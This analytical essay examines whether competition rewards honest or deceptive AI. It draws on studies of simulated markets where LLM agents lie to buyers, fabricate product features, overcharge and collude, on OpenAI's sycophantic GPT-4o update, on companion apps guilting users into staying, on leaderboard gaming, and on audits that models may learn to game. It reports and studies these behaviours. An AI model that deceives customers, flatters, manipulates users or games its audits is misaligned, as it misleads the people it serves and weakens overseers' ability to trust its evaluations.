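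A simple example shows how much depends on the client. Suppose a lie always sounds better than the truth, but the client catches each lie with probability *q* and rejects the liar. When two liars compete, each wins with probability (1 − *q*²)/2. An honest bidder beats a liar only if the client catches the lie, which happens with probability *q*. Lying is then stable if

(1 − *q*²)/2 > *q*, or *q* < 0.41

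Honesty is stable if *q* is above 0.5. Between the two values, liars and honest bidders coexist. The threshold for lying is far higher than the 8 percent in the earlier example of fakers, because here a bidder who lies successfully can win the whole contract.

The client in Ying and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* could not check anything, so *q* was close to zero. Lying would probably be stable under those conditions, but the experiment did not test this. A test would introduce a few honest agents into a population of liars, copy the agents that won, and follow both types for many generations. Ying and colleagues instead let each agent revise its instructions once and copied none of them. Their results show only that agents rewarded solely for winning did not become more honest after one round of reflection.

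### When experience outweighs training

Misconduct can also spread after training if agents learn from their own results or imitate each other. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied this by giving agents a record of earlier choices and rewards, without changing their weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to use a programming tool for mathematics, then gave it up to five easy problems that didn't require the tool before testing it on hard ones. After five easy problems, a version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 17.2 percent of hard problems, down from 57.3 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. That left it less accurate than the original model, which fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent. The trained model carried a habit over to problems where it didn't fit, and there is no sign that it was pursuing its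 own interests.

Another experiment is closer to market competition. Eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and otherwise it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail. If the other seven agents decide independently, this requires each of them to collude with a probability of at least 9 percent when two colluders are needed, 36 percent when four are needed, 64 percent when six are needed and 91 percent when all eight are needed.

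When collusion needed four participants to succeed, 76.8 percent of the original agents colluded at first. Reinforcement learning against collusion reduced this to 35.7 percent, about the break-even point, but the rate rose over the next rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When it needed six or eight participants, collusion declined as agents saw it fail, often to almost nothing by the third round.

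In a third experiment, agents bargained in groups over a number that some were supposed to raise and others to lower. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their assigned side, but agents trained to keep to their side stayed on it fairly consistently for all six rounds. This weakens the paper's general conclusion that training offers little protection. None of the three experiments involved deceiving customers.

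### Reputation, deposits and penalties

Real customers can return to an honest seller, leave a bad review or demand their money back. Four studies from 2026 added protections like these.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for services such as medical or legal advice, where customers often don't know what they need. Four experts competed for four customers, and GPT-5.1 played all eight. An expensive treatment solved any problem, while a cheap one solved only small problems. Experts could give the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one, and could still charge for the expensive one.

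Repeat dealing did little to make the experts honest. Over 16 rounds, experts with no stated goal and experts told to maximize their own earnings nearly always planned to cheat, even when customers could recognize who had cheated them before. Customers chose mainly on price and kept going back to experts who had cheated them. With self-interested experts, customers earned a total of $55 when they could recognize the experts and $160 when they could not. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

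Showing customers which treatment they had received did not reliably help either. A rule that made experts liable for solving the problem worked much better. Erlei and Meub tested it in single-round markets, where it ended inadequate treatment and led every customer to take part, though many experts still overcharged.

Public ratings also have a weakness, because they stop mattering to a seller who is about to leave the market. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had GPT-4o play sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality item, $1 on an honestly described low-quality one and $6 by passing off low quality as high. With ratings as the only protection, about 13 percent of sales were counterfeit. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller said it intended to take advantage of the market's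 final rounds.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. A seller who backed a false claim earned $6 per item but lost the $8 if challenged, so cheating earned less on average than the honest seller's $4 once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeits fell to 3 percent of sales. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. In an earlier experiment by Swapneel Mehta and colleagues, AI sellers also cheated human buyers less when such deposits were available, and honest sellers earned more.

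The size of the effect is uncertain, since Lei and colleagues ran each market only five times and the number of counterfeits varied widely. When they let sellers message each other and put the sellers under financial pressure, counterfeits fell from about 46 per run to between 7 and 10 without deposits, a larger drop than deposits had produced. Adding deposits nearly eliminated cheating when sellers faced higher fees or debt, but made little difference during a price war.

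Deposits work only if someone can establish the truth. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that platforms can use when complaints are their only evidence. Four different models acted as sellers and wrote listings for real products. Under competitive pressure, the models invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, despite an instruction to be honest. Models acting as buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature at least 80 percent of the time.

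The platform lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = *k* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's current reputation, and *k* and *λ* set the severity. The allowance *τ* covers complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake. Trusted sellers receive a larger penalty for the same complaints because customers check their claims less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales with the allowance, but lost 9 percent of them under a flat penalty without one.

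The penalty took sales away from liars, so it could shift a market toward honest sellers even if no seller changed its behavior. The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote, but they became much more honest when Yang and colleagues added a note, after each drop in reputation, reminding them to reconsider what might have lost them sales. Fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. Sellers that didn't keep the note in memory went back to inventing features as soon as their reputation recovered. Their honesty only looked like friendliness, since it lasted only while lying reduced their sales.

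Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that heavier penalties can also weaken enforcement, because an auditor has less reason to look for misconduct when penalties deter it. If a check costs the auditor $1 and catching a false answer earns $20, checking pays only when more than 5 percent of answers are false. The researchers therefore adjusted the rewards of the model and its auditor together, which reduced made-up content on programming tests by up to 52 percent.

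Whether honest agents would spread also depends on what they earn. In Erlei and Meub's markets, experts told to maximize the combined earnings of both sides rarely cheated, but they charged so little that they lost money, so a real market would drive them out. Experts told to care about fairness did better, and they earned more than any other kind of expert when customers could see which treatment they had received. In an earlier experiment by Erlei, human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating decisions to an AI whose goals customers could read. This gives honest sellers a way to stand out, provided that the AI follows its published goals.

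## What users, buyers and developers have rewarded

In the simulated markets, language models usually played the customers. The best-documented case of real people choosing among AI variants is GPT-4o, because OpenAI published two accounts of how it came to release the variant HH and then withdraw it.

### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI usually updates a model by testing many small changes to its training separately and then combining them. OpenAI says the April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

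The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken OpenAI's check on flattery, since users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Using the ratings was still a reasonable idea, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened in general.

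The resulting model praised people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not wanted this, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone. OpenAI ran tests for deception and false statements, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a release. The company therefore had only a few testers' unease to weigh against good scores and satisfied users. It released the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

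OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that the model was misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The users in the A/B test had liked the model, yet within days other users were complaining about it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mismatch to too much focus on short-term feedback, which did not show how people's use of the model would change over time. The size of the audience probably mattered too. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even one in a thousand objecting would have been half a million people. The complaints therefore don't show that most users disliked HH. OpenAI withdrew the model without waiting for customers to leave, because a visible minority objected and the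 company agreed with them.

This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that developers correct AI models that misbehave. OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Whether people prefer flattery

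HH differed from its predecessor in many ways, so its popularity in the A/B test does not prove that users liked the flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in three experiments with 2,405 people.

A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read an AI reply that either approved of that person's conduct or criticized it. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had a hidden instruction to treat their actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"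 or the opposite.

These are the average ratings of people who got the approving AI, compared with those of people who got the critical one:

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
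| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People therefore preferred the AI that made them less willing to apologize. Many also called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who had talked to the critical AI did. This fits the functional definition of deception given earlier. If people return to a flattering AI because they think it has judged them impartially, a false belief is helping it spread.

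In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same replies, but Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

The 13 percent difference in the table is in how willing people said they were to return, rated on a seven-point scale after a single session, and nobody checked whether they came back. Even a small difference in actual return rates could compound into a large one. If a flattering assistant kept 13 percent more of its users each month than an equally popular rival, and neither gained new ones, it would have about twice as many after six months (1.13⁶ ≈ 2.08).

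Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results might therefore partly reflect dislike of an AI instructed to condemn whatever the person had done. Some participants in the live conversations may have been in the right, in which case the critical AI gave them bad advice. The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they prefer flattery to tactful honesty.

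Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 widely used models approved of what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 percent more often than people. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51 percent of the time. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced about the same result. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 statements, so it explicitly approved of about a tenth of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues report that the overall pattern also holds when they count less explicit replies.

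### Chatbots that keep people talking

Companies that make companion chatbots have an especially strong incentive to make them please users. In 2023, researchers at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, described making its chatbots more engaging by using a second model to predict which of several possible replies would keep the user talking. The app sent that reply, without separately measuring whether staying was good for the user. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and the researchers estimated that user retention rose by more than 30 percent.

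In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app.

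A company that keeps whichever variant produces the longest conversations may therefore choose one that eventually drives users away. It might choose differently if it measured how many people were still using the app a year later. That measure would remove tactics that users come to resent, but not flattery they never recognize. The farewell study does not show where the apps' tactics came from, which could be deliberate design, training on engagement or imitation of human conversation.

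### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers also select variants by how well they do in public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates players' strength from their wins and losses. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

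chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

where *A* and *B* are the two scores. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If each score depends partly on luck, the top variant of 27 will usually have been lucky as well as good, so its score will overstate its quality.

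To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But someone who publishes only the best score can exploit such errors. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score about 20 points too high.

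The two sides disagree more sharply about a simulation. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which would disappear as new users voted. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, adds that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much its creators assumed the variants would differ.

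The two sides disagree partly because their simulations measure different things. The critique used identical submissions, so any gain came from luck. Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in quality, so their figure also includes the gain from finding a better one. New votes on the published model will remove the part of its score that came from luck, but not the part that reflects what voters like.

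Arena's operators welcome that second part. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps companies to "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true of traits that voters can judge, but HH also did well when users compared it with its predecessor. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick "optimized for conversationality" reached second place on the site, but it differed from the version the public could use. Arena now requires companies to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are the same, and it removes the score if they turn out to differ.

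Companies can also train on the votes and prompts they collect from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model rather than people judges the answers. The experiment shows that a model can become much better at one kind of contest without becoming much better in general, though it does not show how far a model could climb the real ranking this way.

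Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several members of Singh's group worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own product.

### What spreads in families of open models

Anyone can copy and alter a model with publicly available weights, so many people help choose which models are used to make new ones. Laufer and colleagues used data from Hugging Face to trace several traits from parent models to the models derived from them.

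In about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child model pairs, the child had a different license from its parent. The changes were mostly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma license restricts how people use the model and requires them to pass on its terms. Its descendants most often switched to licenses without these conditions, even though this might break the original agreement. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to move toward English.

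Documentation also got shorter, with a child model's description on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 percent of derivative models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers face pressure to save effort and that their fine-tuning software often writes the description. As a result, people choosing among later generations have less information about each model.

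In terms of the Price equation, comparing parent models with their children measures transmission, so it doesn't show whether selection favors permissive, English-speaking, poorly documented models. To measure selection, researchers would have to find out whether models with a given trait leave more descendants than models without it. They would also have to choose a measure of success, such as downloads or number of children, because different measures rank different models first. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, while the one with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

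None of these traits is honesty or friendliness, so the study cannot show whether those are increasing or decreasing. Researchers could use the same family trees to find out. They could give a sample of parent and child models the same honesty tests, then measure how much honesty changes from parent to child and whether more honest parents have more children.

### What buyers can check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge *search* qualities before they pay and *experience* qualities once they have used the product. They often cannot judge *credence* qualities, such as whether a repair was necessary, even afterward. AI models have all three:

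| Trait | When a buyer can judge it |
|---|---|
| Price and speed | Before buying |
| Whether its programs pass sound tests | Soon after starting to use it |
| How often it fails at routine work | After many tasks, if the failures are visible |
| Whether its medical or legal advice was sound | Much later, or never |
| Whether its praise was deserved | Often only by asking someone else |
| How it behaves when nobody checks | Only if somebody investigates |

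Competition should most reliably improve the traits near the top of the table. For traits lower in the table, it increasingly rewards whatever buyers take as a sign of quality, such as a confident tone.

Businesses can judge reliability better than most individuals because they use AI more. Suppose one model gets 2 percent of invoices wrong and another 3 percent. A company that processes 5,000 invoices a month will find about 100 errors with the first and 150 with the second, a clear difference. Someone who gives an assistant ten tasks a week will see about 10 errors a year with one and 16 with the other, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Business customers therefore have the means and a motive to pay for reliability and to leave after failures. But the company will notice only errors that someone eventually catches, so an AI agent that hid its mistakes would appear more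 reliable than one that didn't.

*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that markets and laws will constrain AI products as they do other goods, whatever the developers' values. The essay concedes that this constraint could weaken if a few companies dominate the industry, since customers would have fewer alternatives. Laws matter most for the failures in the lower rows of the table, because customers cannot punish failures they never discover.

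### A race toward alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition is already making AI safer, because pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for finding and fixing misbehavior. The main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other faults. A separate model scores the results. According to Rinehart, scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially during 2025, even as the models became more capable.

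This is evidence against the view that competition must make AI models behave worse. Rinehart's explanation also fits the GPT-4o case, in which an embarrassing failure led OpenAI to add tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports a bigger sacrifice than adding tests. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety.

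It is less clear that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart says xAI was "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. The differences between companies may therefore reflect their priorities more than pressure from rivals. Rinehart also gives no figures on whether customers paid more for the better-behaved models or abandoned the others.

Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that the audits provide a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can keep making changes that improve the score. A developer who does this is selecting for good behavior in audits. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game such tests. If an audit misses some faults, repeated selection on its scores could favor models with those faults, as in the antibiotic argument of Müller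 and colleagues.

Improved scores are still some evidence that models have become better behaved, because such scores are more likely if they have than if they haven't. They would be stronger evidence if developers followed Mallen's advice to keep some checks out of training. Rinehart also acknowledges that the trend may not continue as capabilities grow.

### Developers as judges of their own models

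Developers can look for faults that customers would never notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of risk, including catastrophic harm from models whose aims conflict with people's. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that their known faults are unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have dangerous aims. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

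Anthropic bases its confidence about unnoticed misalignment partly on experience with earlier models. This experience is useful evidence only to the extent that its tests would have caught problems in those models, because the company would have counted a misaligned model that passed every test as a success. Anthropic lists related limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that some faults may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

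METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

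The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the models for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that it removed nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, the low rating is weak evidence that selection has given them friendly motives. The rating is also likely to become less reassuring, because Anthropic and its competitors choose each new model partly for being more capable than the last, which steadily removes the main reason METR gave for agreeing that the risk was low. To justify the same rating for a much more capable model, a developer would need better evidence about its motives or stronger safeguards.
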